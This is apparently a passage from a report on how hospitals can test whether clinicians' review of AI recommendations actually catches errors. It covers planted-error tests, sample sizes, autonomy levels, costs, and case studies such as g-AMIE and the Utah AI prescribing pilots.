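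Official guidance on clinical AI often calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether that oversight works, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026). Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that staff have been trained and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a hospital could pass while its clinicians missed most errors. An auditor can instead have people oversee the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. Langer and colleagues warn that this is expensive, that results may not apply in other settings, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the test.

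### The break-even rate for wrong overrides

Review improves on approving everything only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a clinician who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30. Overriding 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2%, would cancel that gain. A clinician who overrides fewer does better than the AI alone, which is the first of Schlicker and colleagues' two standards.

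More generally, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that the clinician corrects:

break-even rate = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

The share of correct advice a clinician can override before review does more harm than good falls quickly as tools improve. If the tool is right 99% of the time and the clinician still catches 60% of its errors, that share is only about 0.6%.

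This calculation counts all mistakes equally. If the hospital thinks a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, the break-even rate for the 95% tool rises to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that clinicians who catch an error choose the right treatment instead, and that every override of correct advice leads to a wrong treatment. These assumptions are more reasonable for apixaban than for sepsis treatment, which has no single correct dose.

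### Using past or invented patients

A hospital should never plant errors in live orders. A planted overdose could reach a patient if the clinician, the pharmacist and the nurse all missed it. Software could cancel the order as soon as the clinician approved it, but the software might fail, and the clinician might already have told the patient or a nurse about the dose.

The hospital can instead replay a past case, showing the record as it stood when the clinician made the decision, or use an invented patient. Either way, the test should run in a copy of the record system that cannot send orders to the pharmacy.

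*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test environment at Johns Hopkins, where staff tried AI tools on 6,941 real patient messages without touching live records. The software for removing personal details caught about 95% of them in a checked sample, so the team still treated every processed message as confidential. Users also asked for more information about each patient. That information matters even more in a test of thick understanding, because clinicians can't connect a recommendation to a laboratory result that the test leaves out.

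American hospitals already check their prescribing software with a test from the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals on safety. Hospitals enter simulated patients and drug orders into their own record systems to see whether the software warns about dangerous orders. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that the orders come from real incidents in which patients suffered serious harm or died. The test examines only the software, but a hospital could use the same kind of case to test clinicians too.

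### Three versions of the apixaban case

The test should mix correct recommendations, general errors and patient-specific errors. A hospital can make all three from one case, such as that of the 82-year-old who weighs 71 kg and has atrial fibrillation.

| Version | Creatinine today | AI recommendation | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 1.1 | 5 mg twice daily | Approve |
| General error | 1.1 | 10 mg twice daily, long term | Change to 5 mg |
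| Patient-specific error | 1.7, but the AI used an old value of 1.1 | 5 mg twice daily | Change to 2.5 mg |

The AI recommends 5 mg in both the correct version and the version with the patient-specific error, so clinicians can tell them apart only by checking the record. The correct version also identifies clinicians who reduce the dose for everyone over 80. Each clinician should see only one version, because seeing two would reveal what had changed.

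The results are easier to interpret when the hospital looks at all three kinds of recommendation together:

| General errors caught | Patient-specific errors caught | Correct advice overridden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Few | Little | Thin understanding |
| Most | Most | Little | Thick understanding |
| Most | Most | A lot | Distrust of the tool |
| Few | Few | Little | Approving without reading, or deferring to the tool |

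These explanations are likely but not certain. A clinician might notice the new creatinine result and still defer to the tool, and this would look the same as thin understanding. The hospital can ask the five interview questions after some of the cases to check the explanation.

The test should also record which parts of the chart clinicians opened and how long they took. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, hidden defects or obvious failures. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A clinician who looks up only the standard apixaban dose is making the same kind of generic check.

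Before the test starts, the hospital has to define what counts as catching a planted error. The strictest definition requires the clinician to choose an acceptable treatment. A looser one also counts stopping the order to ask a senior colleague, which is often sensible on a ward. The catch rate in Festor and colleagues' study depended on the definition used, so the hospital should report cases where the clinician stopped to ask separately.

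### How airports use fictitious threats

Airports have planted errors in routine work for years. In a practice called threat image projection, software adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real bombs are so rare that screeners get almost no practice at finding them, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically add fictitious threats to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and immediately learn whether it was fictitious. If it was, they check the bag again without the added image.

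The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires these systems to give screeners no hint that a fictitious threat is coming and to show them a message afterwards, whether they found it or missed it. Authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date, and the systems must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

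Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictitious threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past security. Screeners who found more fictitious threats were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictitious threats. A hospital whose clinicians catch 80% of planted errors should likewise not assume that they catch 80% of real ones.

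One reason may be that some fictitious threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The ratings showed visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios in 34% of the images. For example, screeners described a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding bombs. Clinicians could do the same if planted recommendations had odd wording or a different layout.

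Some American airports had problems running such tests. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results from fictitious threats in fiscal year 2013, partly because the software did not work on some new machines. GAO later recorded that the government had acted on its recommendation to collect the missing results.

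When an outside contractor repeated the covert tests at 40 airports, screeners generally did worse than in earlier tests by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. A hospital that asks a ward's own doctors to write its test cases could easily have the same trouble keeping them secret.

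The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied produced no usable figure for false alarms, meaning bags that screeners wrongly suspected. A false alarm at an airport usually means a short delay while someone searches a bag, but overriding a correct AI recommendation can deprive a patient of the right treatment. The hospital therefore has to measure how often clinicians override correct recommendations as well as how often they catch planted errors.

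Breast screening in the United Kingdom is a closer precedent. Every reader must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that provides two test sets a year, each with 60 cases and more cancers than usual. According to *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), the scheme added an optional set in 2021 to help readers recognise harmless features, because too many healthy women were being called back for more tests. Calling back a healthy woman is similar to a wrong override. *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019) includes a comparison of 447 readers' test scores with their real work. Readers who were good at both finding cancers and avoiding needless recalls in their real work scored higher on the tests than those who were poor at both.

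### Writing the cases

Neither the vendor nor anyone who works closely with the clinicians taking the test should write the cases. The vendor benefits if clinicians appear to catch its tool's mistakes. A pharmacist and a specialist from another department or hospital would be a good pair to write them. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in PERFORMS, whose organisers choose cases with a panel of experienced breast radiologists.

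The best source of errors to plant is the tool's own record, including incident reports and cases where clinicians were right to override it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases. Invented errors may not resemble the ones the tool makes, so clinicians who are good at catching them could still often miss the tool's real errors.

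*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test judgment, which hospitals could adapt. The test writers first work out the right answer independently, keep a checked reference version, and then change one thing. In a hospital, two experts could each choose a treatment from the record without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they disagree, the case is unsuitable for a planted error. Dr Parker's patient with the small clot would fail this check, since guidelines leave the choice of treatment to the physician.

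The writers can produce a realistic patient-specific error by giving the tool an outdated fact. If they run the apixaban tool with the old creatinine, it will recommend 5 mg with its usual wording and rationale. They then show this recommendation beside a record containing the new result.

For more complicated tools, they may first have to find out which facts matter. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, did this with an AI system that diagnoses emergency patients. They removed particular results and ran the cases again. Removing lipase and amylase, two blood tests for pancreatitis, lowered the system's accuracy in patients with that disease by 54 percentage points, but removing the imaging reports or routine blood tests made no difference.

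The first set of planted errors will probably be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, and the AI systems found its first attempts too easily. Making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for instance removing the sentence that explained how a paper's main measure was calculated. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a weight-based dose for a patient whose weight nobody recorded.

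The hospital should try the cases on a few clinicians who won't take the test. It can drop errors that everyone catches and look again at those that nobody catches, which may be unfair rather than difficult. American airport officials review their fictitious threats in much the same way.

### How many recommendations should be wrong

A realistic error rate makes the test very long. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a clinician must judge 400 cases to see ten general and ten patient-specific errors, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes per case. If a third are wrong, 60 cases are enough, and the test takes two hours.

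The shorter test will probably overstate how well clinicians catch errors, because its frequent errors keep them alert. A hospital can run the short test first, then give some clinicians a longer series with a realistic error rate, spread over several months. If they catch a much smaller share of the errors in the longer series, the short test's catch rate is too high to represent routine practice.

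The time allowed also affects what the test measures. If clinicians get ten minutes for a decision that normally takes 30 seconds, the test can show whether they are able to catch a planted error, but not whether they would catch it during a shift.

### Consent and debriefing

Replayed cases use real patients' records, so the hospital needs permission under its privacy rules. Simulated patients avoid this problem. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the review board waived consent for research with the Leapfrog test because it involved no real patients or data.

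A hospital with a waiver for software tests still has obligations to its clinicians when the test measures their performance. It should tell them beforehand that some recommendations will be wrong, who will see their individual results and what could follow from a low score. It should not say how many errors there are or which cases contain them. Airport screeners similarly know that the system monitors them, but not when the next fake threat will appear.

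A secret test would keep clinicians from being more careful than usual, but it would damage trust. Clinicians who later learned of it might suspect that real recommendations were planted errors. They could then wrongly override more of them, which could harm patients.

The debriefing should come after the last case. Screeners get immediate feedback, which helps them learn, but in a hospital test it would also teach clinicians what kind of error to look for in the next case. At the debriefing, each clinician should see every error they missed, every correct recommendation they rejected, and the fact in the record that decided each case, so that nobody leaves believing a planted dose was right. Auditors at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also discussed the result of each covert test with the screeners involved.

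### How many planted errors are needed

The number of errors depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the catch rate. The usual formula, for 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* is the acceptable margin of error. If the hospital expects clinicians to catch 80% of errors and wants a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the required number is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 61.4, which rounds up to 62 planted errors.

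This is the number of errors, not the number of recommendations, and researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* reports a planned total of 278 patients. A later check of the calculation showed that the study had needed 196 patients with lesions, which meant recruiting about 784. A hospital that planned for 62 recommendations, a third of them wrong, would have only about 21 errors.

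The formula also assumes the answers are independent, but ten answers from one clinician are likely to be similar because they reflect the same habits and knowledge. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, as *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* explains. Here *m* is the number of planted errors each clinician sees, and *r* is the correlation within a clinician, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians.

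If each clinician sees ten errors and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and the hospital needs about 117 planted errors. Twelve clinicians who each see ten would provide 120. The hospital needs this many of each kind of error, so the same clinicians would also have to see about ten general errors each.

A correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the hospital should recalculate with its own results. *Assessment of a Simulated Case-Based Measurement of Physician Diagnostic Performance* found a low correlation for single cases, which offers some support for a small figure. But *Evaluating Multimodal Vision Frontier Models for Grading Neuroforaminal Stenosis*, which took ten measurements from each patient's scan, assumed 0.25. At that level the hospital would need about 200 planted errors. It can reduce the number by testing more clinicians with fewer errors each. If each clinician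 sees only five errors and the correlation is 0.1, about 86 errors are enough, which would require 18 clinicians.

The errors are also a sample. If all 12 clinicians see the same ten errors, the result may depend heavily on those ten. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes this point about psychology experiments, where researchers want their conclusions to hold for other materials as well as other people. The hospital could write 30 errors and give each clinician a random ten.

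The rate of wrong overrides is hard to measure with a test of this size. If 12 clinicians each see 40 correct recommendations and together override 3% of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 4.5%, even before allowing for the correlation. That range includes the break-even rate of 3.2%, so the hospital could not tell whether review was helping. The expert review of real overrides can provide a better estimate because the log contains thousands of decisions.

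Ten planted errors are too few to measure any one clinician's ability reliably. Someone who catches 80% of errors on average has about a one-in-eight chance of catching six or fewer out of ten. Someone who catches 60% has about a one-in-six chance of catching eight or more. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 fictitious threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 80% when a low score has consequences for the individual, which took 214 threats on average. A hospital can therefore use ten planted errors per clinician to assess its clinicians as a group, but the results don't justify disciplining any of them.

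### Whether thick understanding catches more errors

The planted-error test measures how many errors clinicians catch. A hospital deciding whether to require thick understanding also needs to know whether clinicians who have it catch more of this tool's errors than those who don't. It can find out by giving the same clinicians both the planted-error test and the interviews that test understanding. The interviews should use different cases from the planted errors. Otherwise, a clinician who had just caught the creatinine error could easily say which fact mattered, and the two tests would measure the same thing.

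Suppose six clinicians pass the thick questions and six do not, and each then sees ten patient-specific errors. If those who passed catch 42 of 60 errors (70%) and the others catch 24 (40%), the gap is 30 percentage points.

The uncertainty in the gap comes from both groups:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.17

The 95% interval is therefore 30 points plus or minus 17, or 13 to 47. To allow for correlation within clinicians, the hospital multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.9, which widens the interval to between 7 and 53 points. Even this interval is probably a little too narrow, because each group has only six clinicians.

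This result would suggest that thick understanding goes with catching more errors, but the advantage could be small or very large. If the groups had instead caught 36 and 33 errors, the gap would be 5 points, with a corrected interval from about −19 to 29. A hospital could not conclude from this that thick understanding makes no difference.

### Separating understanding from general skill

Even the 30-point gap doesn't prove that thick understanding caused clinicians to catch more errors. Those who passed the questions may also have more experience, know more about the drugs or be less tired, and any of these could help them both answer questions and catch errors.

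Clinicians can catch general errors without the patient's details, so these errors serve as a comparison. If those who passed are just more skilled or alert, they should also catch more general errors. Suppose they catch 48 of 60 general errors and the others catch 45. That gap is only 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for patient-specific errors, so general skill seems to explain little of the larger gap. If the gap were 30 points for both kinds of error, skill would be the better explanation.

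The comparison is imprecise. The difference between the two gaps is 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 48 even without allowing for correlation. The comparison also fails if the general errors are too easy, because when both groups catch nearly all of them, the more skilled group has little room to do better. Buser and colleagues saw a similar problem with screeners, whose scores became harder to tell apart as their average hit rate passed 90%.

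Tests that use general errors can also miss some kinds of skill. For example, a kidney specialist may be especially good at noticing changes in creatinine but no better than anyone else at rejecting an absurd dose.

Randomisation deals with this better. Langer and colleagues suggest controlled experiments to compare ways of designing oversight, such as different explanations. A hospital could use the same method to test the effect of access to the chart. Each clinician would judge a random half of the cases with the full record and the other half with only the AI's summary. Each clinician would be compared with themselves, so differences in skill between clinicians could not explain the result.

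If the deciding fact is only in the full record, clinicians without the record have no good way to catch the error, so those who have it will almost certainly catch more errors. A small advantage would be more informative, because it would mean that clinicians could see the fact but didn't connect it with the recommendation, as apparently happened in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment.

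Randomising review time may be more useful for a hospital planning its workflow. Clinicians could have 30 seconds for some cases and three minutes for others, with the full record available in both. If the extra time helps them catch many more patient-specific errors but hardly any more general ones, they are probably using it to think about the patient. If it mainly increases wrong overrides, longer reviews could do more harm than good.

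A hospital cannot assign thick understanding at random, so these experiments show only the effect of the record or the extra time. Asking clinicians the interview questions after some cases would help to connect that effect to understanding. If clinicians with more time also gave better answers about the patient, it would be more plausible that they caught more errors because they understood more.

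### Responsibility when understanding catches no extra errors

If a much larger test found that clinicians with thin understanding catch the same share of a tool's errors as those with thick understanding, the case for thick understanding as a safeguard against those errors would be weak. But the test could not show whether a clinician needs thick understanding to be responsible for the decision.

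*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition for meaningful human control called tracing. It requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it, so that they can hold that person responsible. On this view, understanding is part of what makes someone responsible, whether or not it improves the results. But the condition doesn't specify how much they must understand about a particular patient, and a clinician who knew the tool's strengths and weaknesses might meet it while understanding little about that patient.

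Someone who favours thick understanding could reply that a patient is entitled to a doctor who can answer "Why this, for me?", even if the answer would never change the treatment. A supporter of thin understanding could say that the time spent preparing that answer would do more good for another patient. The test can show how long the answer takes to prepare, but not whether the patient is entitled to that time.

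## Setting the approval rule from the results

Once a hospital has tested its clinicians, it can decide how much review each kind of AI recommendation needs. This depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, whether staff could undo it in time, and how many errors clinicians catch in practice before approving. One tool may need several rules. For example, software that drafts care plans could reasonably book a follow-up visit by itself but need a clinician's careful review before it starts a patient on a blood thinner.

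### Where case-by-case approval begins and ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of autonomy for clinical AI. It assigns a level to a particular task and action within a workflow, not to a whole product. The table applies the scale to apixaban.

| Level | Name | What an apixaban tool would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Display the label's dosing criteria |
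| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend 5 mg and leave the clinician to write the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the 5 mg order and wait for approval |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Order the dose itself for patients within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjust treatment over months as results change |

Case-by-case approval applies only at A2, where the software starts preparing actions that the system can carry out. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the system releases such an action. From A3, the system can act without anyone authorising the particular case at the time.

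The word "informed" matters most here. A clinician who clicks "approve" on a prepared order has authorised it explicitly and for that patient. But if the hospital relies on approval to catch patient-specific errors, a clinician with limited understanding is not informed enough to catch them. The hospital's written rule is then A2, but its practice is close to A3, without the limits and monitoring that A3 would need. Interviews and planted errors can reveal this mismatch.

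Hospital policies may not be ready for AI that acts. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) reports that most governance frameworks at academic medical centres were designed for AI that only advises. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and they don't treat the higher levels as a goal.

### Five possible rules

A hospital can require thick understanding for every approval and give clinicians enough time and information to reach it. This rule suits treatments that could do serious harm and depend on facts the system may lack. It is also the most expensive rule, and tired reviewers may not reach the understanding it requires. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Several of these researchers work for Grow Therapy, whose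 AI coaching tool would be much less useful if clinicians had to review every reply. Their objection applies more to a clinician working through a long queue than to one who approves a few orders during a ward round.

Thin approval is reasonable for low-risk, reversible treatment, such as a moisturiser for dry skin, if the hospital also monitors the system's results. Thin approval takes little time and can still stop general errors. However, the hospital can detect a pattern of patient-specific errors through monitoring only after some patients have received the wrong treatment. The hospital should tell staff that a signature under this rule does not mean anyone has checked the treatment against the whole record.

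A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed, but may also override more correct recommendations. The careful clinician in the planted-error example corrected 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations and overrode 19 correct ones, a net gain of 11. If a second clinician independently performs just as well, and either can override the AI, together they correct 42 errors but override about 38 correct recommendations, which reduces the net gain to about 4.

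The second reviewer is still worthwhile if missed errors are much worse than wrong overrides. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrong override, the gain rises from the equivalent of 71 wrong overrides avoided to about 88. In practice, the two reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors, so the benefit will be smaller. A pharmacist who opens the laboratory results is likely to add more than a second doctor who reads the same summary as the first.

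Letting the AI act within set limits saves the most time and gets treatment to patients sooner. It is also more honest than asking clinicians to sign off on recommendations they have no time to consider. But an error reaches the patient before any clinician sees it, and a software fault can affect many patients in a day. This rule therefore needs a narrow list of treatments, clear criteria for referring a patient to a clinician, and someone with the authority to stop the system. The law may also require a clinician's review, regardless of the test results.

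The hospital's remaining option is to go without the tool. This avoids the tool's errors but brings back the ones clinicians make without it, so the hospital needs to know how often they choose the right treatment on their own. If they do so for 90% of patients alone and 96% with the tool, withdrawing it would harm patients. If they do better alone, or if nobody can check a dangerous recommendation, the hospital should withdraw the tool until that changes.

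### From test results to a rule

The table gives a starting point for tools whose errors could cause serious harm.

| Test result | Rule to consider |
|---|---|
| Clinicians catch most patient-specific errors and override little correct advice | Keep case-by-case approval, with the time and information they had in the test |
| They catch many more with extra time | Give extra time to the recommendations that depend most on the patient |
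| They catch few even with extra time and the full record | Improve the display or the tool's data, or add a different kind of reviewer, then retest |
| They override so much correct advice that review does more harm than good | Find out why, and don't count approval as a safeguard until it improves |
| They do worse with the tool than without it | Stop using it for this task |

If a treatment is low-risk and reversible and the tool is accurate, poor results from clinicians may instead support thin approval or limited AI action. When clinicians add more mistakes than they remove, having them spend longer reviewing a recommendation for a skin cream, for example, is unlikely to help.

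For apixaban, the hospital can predict which recommendations deserve the most attention. Because the label lowers the dose at two of its three criteria, a single outdated value could make the dose wrong when the tool finds that a patient meets one or two. If the patient meets none or all three, two values would have to be wrong. A rule based on this might read:

- A clinician approves every dose before the system releases the order.
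- If the patient meets one or two criteria, or takes a drug that interacts with apixaban, the clinician checks the latest weight, creatinine and drug list before approving.
- A pharmacist reviews a sample of overrides each month.
- The tool goes back to giving advice only, level A1, if clinicians catch fewer than 60% of patient-specific errors in a retest or override more than 3% of correct doses.

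The 82-year-old with the old creatinine result would get the fuller check, because the tool had already counted age as one criterion. The rule would miss a younger patient whose weight and creatinine had both changed since the tool's last data. The limits of 60% and 3% are examples, chosen because they are roughly where reviewing a tool that is right 95% of the time breaks even. A hospital that worried more about missed errors would require a higher catch rate and accept more overrides.

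### What thick approval costs

Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations a day, every day of the year. The table compares one minute of review per recommendation with six, assuming a clinician costs $150 an hour and works 1,700 hours a year.

| | One minute each | Six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician time per day | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| Clinician time per year | About 1,217 hours | 7,300 hours |
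| Full-time clinicians | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Cost per year | About $183,000 | About $1,095,000 |

The longer review costs about $912,000 more a year, and whether that is good value depends on which errors it catches. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are wrong and half of those errors are patient-specific, or five a day. If clinicians catch 40% of these five in a one-minute review and 70% in a six-minute review, the longer review catches 1.5 more a day. Catching each additional error takes about 11 hours of clinician time and costs roughly $1,700. That may be a low price for preventing a dangerous dose of a blood thinner, but few hospitals would pay it to correct a choice of moisturiser.

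When a tool is more accurate, clinicians spend more review time for each extra error they catch. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same review would take about 56 hours for each extra error caught. Longer reviews can also cause more mistakes than they prevent. In the original example, if clinicians with more time also overrode 3% of correct advice instead of 2%, they would add 1.9 mistakes a day, more than the 1.5 they prevented.

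Extra review time helps much more when it goes to the recommendations that depend most on the patient. Suppose the 40 that depend most on the patient include four of the five patient-specific errors. Giving those 40 six minutes each and the other 160 one minute each takes 6 hours 40 minutes a day. The hospital catches 1.2 more errors than it would by giving every recommendation one minute, and each additional error caught takes less than three extra hours of review. This works only if the hospital can identify the right 40, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the other 160 in full.

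### Google's study of physician oversight

A hospital can also save physicians' time by having an AI interview the patient first. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that takes a patient's history by text but is designed not to give individual medical advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these beside the transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until then, so this is A2.

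Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient under the same restriction on advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians then rated the work. An AI rater scored the accuracy of the first diagnosis.

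| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer authorised the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Raters approved of the reviewer's decision | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

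The reviewers authorised g-AMIE's messages as often as those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although raters judged the work that began with g-AMIE to be much better. The authorisation rate is therefore a poor measure of quality. Raters who disapproved of a decision usually did so because the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

Reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses improved them in about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This may be partly because reviewers also edited for billing and for the clinicians who would see the patient next, while the raters may have had other uses in mind. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, which would leave the next clinician with less to check.

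The reviewers did better at correcting invented or misremembered details. In one case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer can find such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, but a question that was never asked is harder to notice. G-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms on the scenarios' checklists, more than either human group, but the reviewers saw only the information collected in the interview. When interviewed later, some reviewers wanted more ways to contact patients directly. Reviewers may need to be able to ask patients further questions to have a thick understanding of a plan.

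Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation took 20 minutes, review would take about 12, twice the six minutes in the staffing example. But this review replaces a consultation instead of adding to one, so it would save almost 27 hours for 200 patients a day. The physicians found the work mentally demanding, so a hospital should not assume they could keep up the same standard all day.

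The study gives more support for a trial of this arrangement than for relying on physicians' edits as a safeguard. The patients were actors, the researchers planted no errors, and the human groups had no training in the unusual task of interviewing without giving advice. The AI also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. A better model would make fewer mistakes, leaving even less for edits to improve, so a hospital would need to test whether its reviewers improve the plans.

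### Utah's staged acne pilot

In autumn 2026, Nolla Health, which has an AI skin-care app, began a state-approved pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Physicians' approval is temporary in this pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The table compares these stages with Liu and Liu's scale and lists the understanding each stage requires.

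| Stage | Physician's role | Level | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | A2 | Thick, before treatment |
| Next 500 patients | Reviews decisions afterwards, every day | A3 | Thick, but only after the prescription |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | A3 | Thick for the sample; knowledge of the tool's overall performance for everyone else |

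Acne is a sensible place to try this. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system offers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne, and chooses from preapproved options using photographs of the face and structured questions. A patient can usually stop a cream that irritates the skin. Even so, a physician in the first stage should consider more than the photograph. For example, doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoids, a common class of acne drug, during pregnancy.

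Daily review can catch such an error quickly, but the patient may already have used the cream. In the last stage, most patients' prescriptions will never reach a physician. The hospital or company must then rely on the app's standard questions, because no clinician will be there to ask others.

The stages include too few patients to rule out rare harms. If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. If the system made a serious error in one of every 1,000 patients, reviewers would have a 61% chance of seeing none among the 500 patients in the second stage. A hospital that copied these stages should set a pass mark for each as well as a number of patients, and return to full approval if the results get worse.

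Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. A 4% disagreement rate would affect about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage. Readers can't tell from this figure how serious the disagreements were, or whether the clinicians had formed their own view before seeing the AI's. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state cannot waive. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

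An older Utah pilot has published results. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the renewal recommendations.

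This second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only cases in which the first physician had hesitated rather than agreed. To find errors the first physician missed, a second physician would also have to check some of the approvals. Doctronic's own physicians produced the data, and the state has since started an independent review.

In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot. It warned that patients who keep refilling drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. This objection concerns thick understanding, because a drug can be safe to renew, with no dangerous interactions, and still no longer be the best choice for the patient. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*,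 2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot and said the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to staged pilots in general because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is fair, but continuous review is better only if reviewers notice what matters. Utah has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), so evidence from hospitals may follow.

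### Retesting after updates

An approval rule is based on tests of a particular version of the tool. An update or a change in settings can affect how often the tool is wrong and which patients it is wrong about. For example, physicians thought 31% of the cases that Doctronic's AI declined to renew were overly cautious referrals, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. That might help patients get their drugs, but the earlier agreement figures would no longer describe the system.

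Routine monitoring is too slow to be the only check. Suppose an update doubles a tool's error rate from 2% to 4%, and experts review 50 random recommendations a week. They would need about 480 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take almost ten weeks. At 200 recommendations a day, the tool would have made about 270 extra errors by then.

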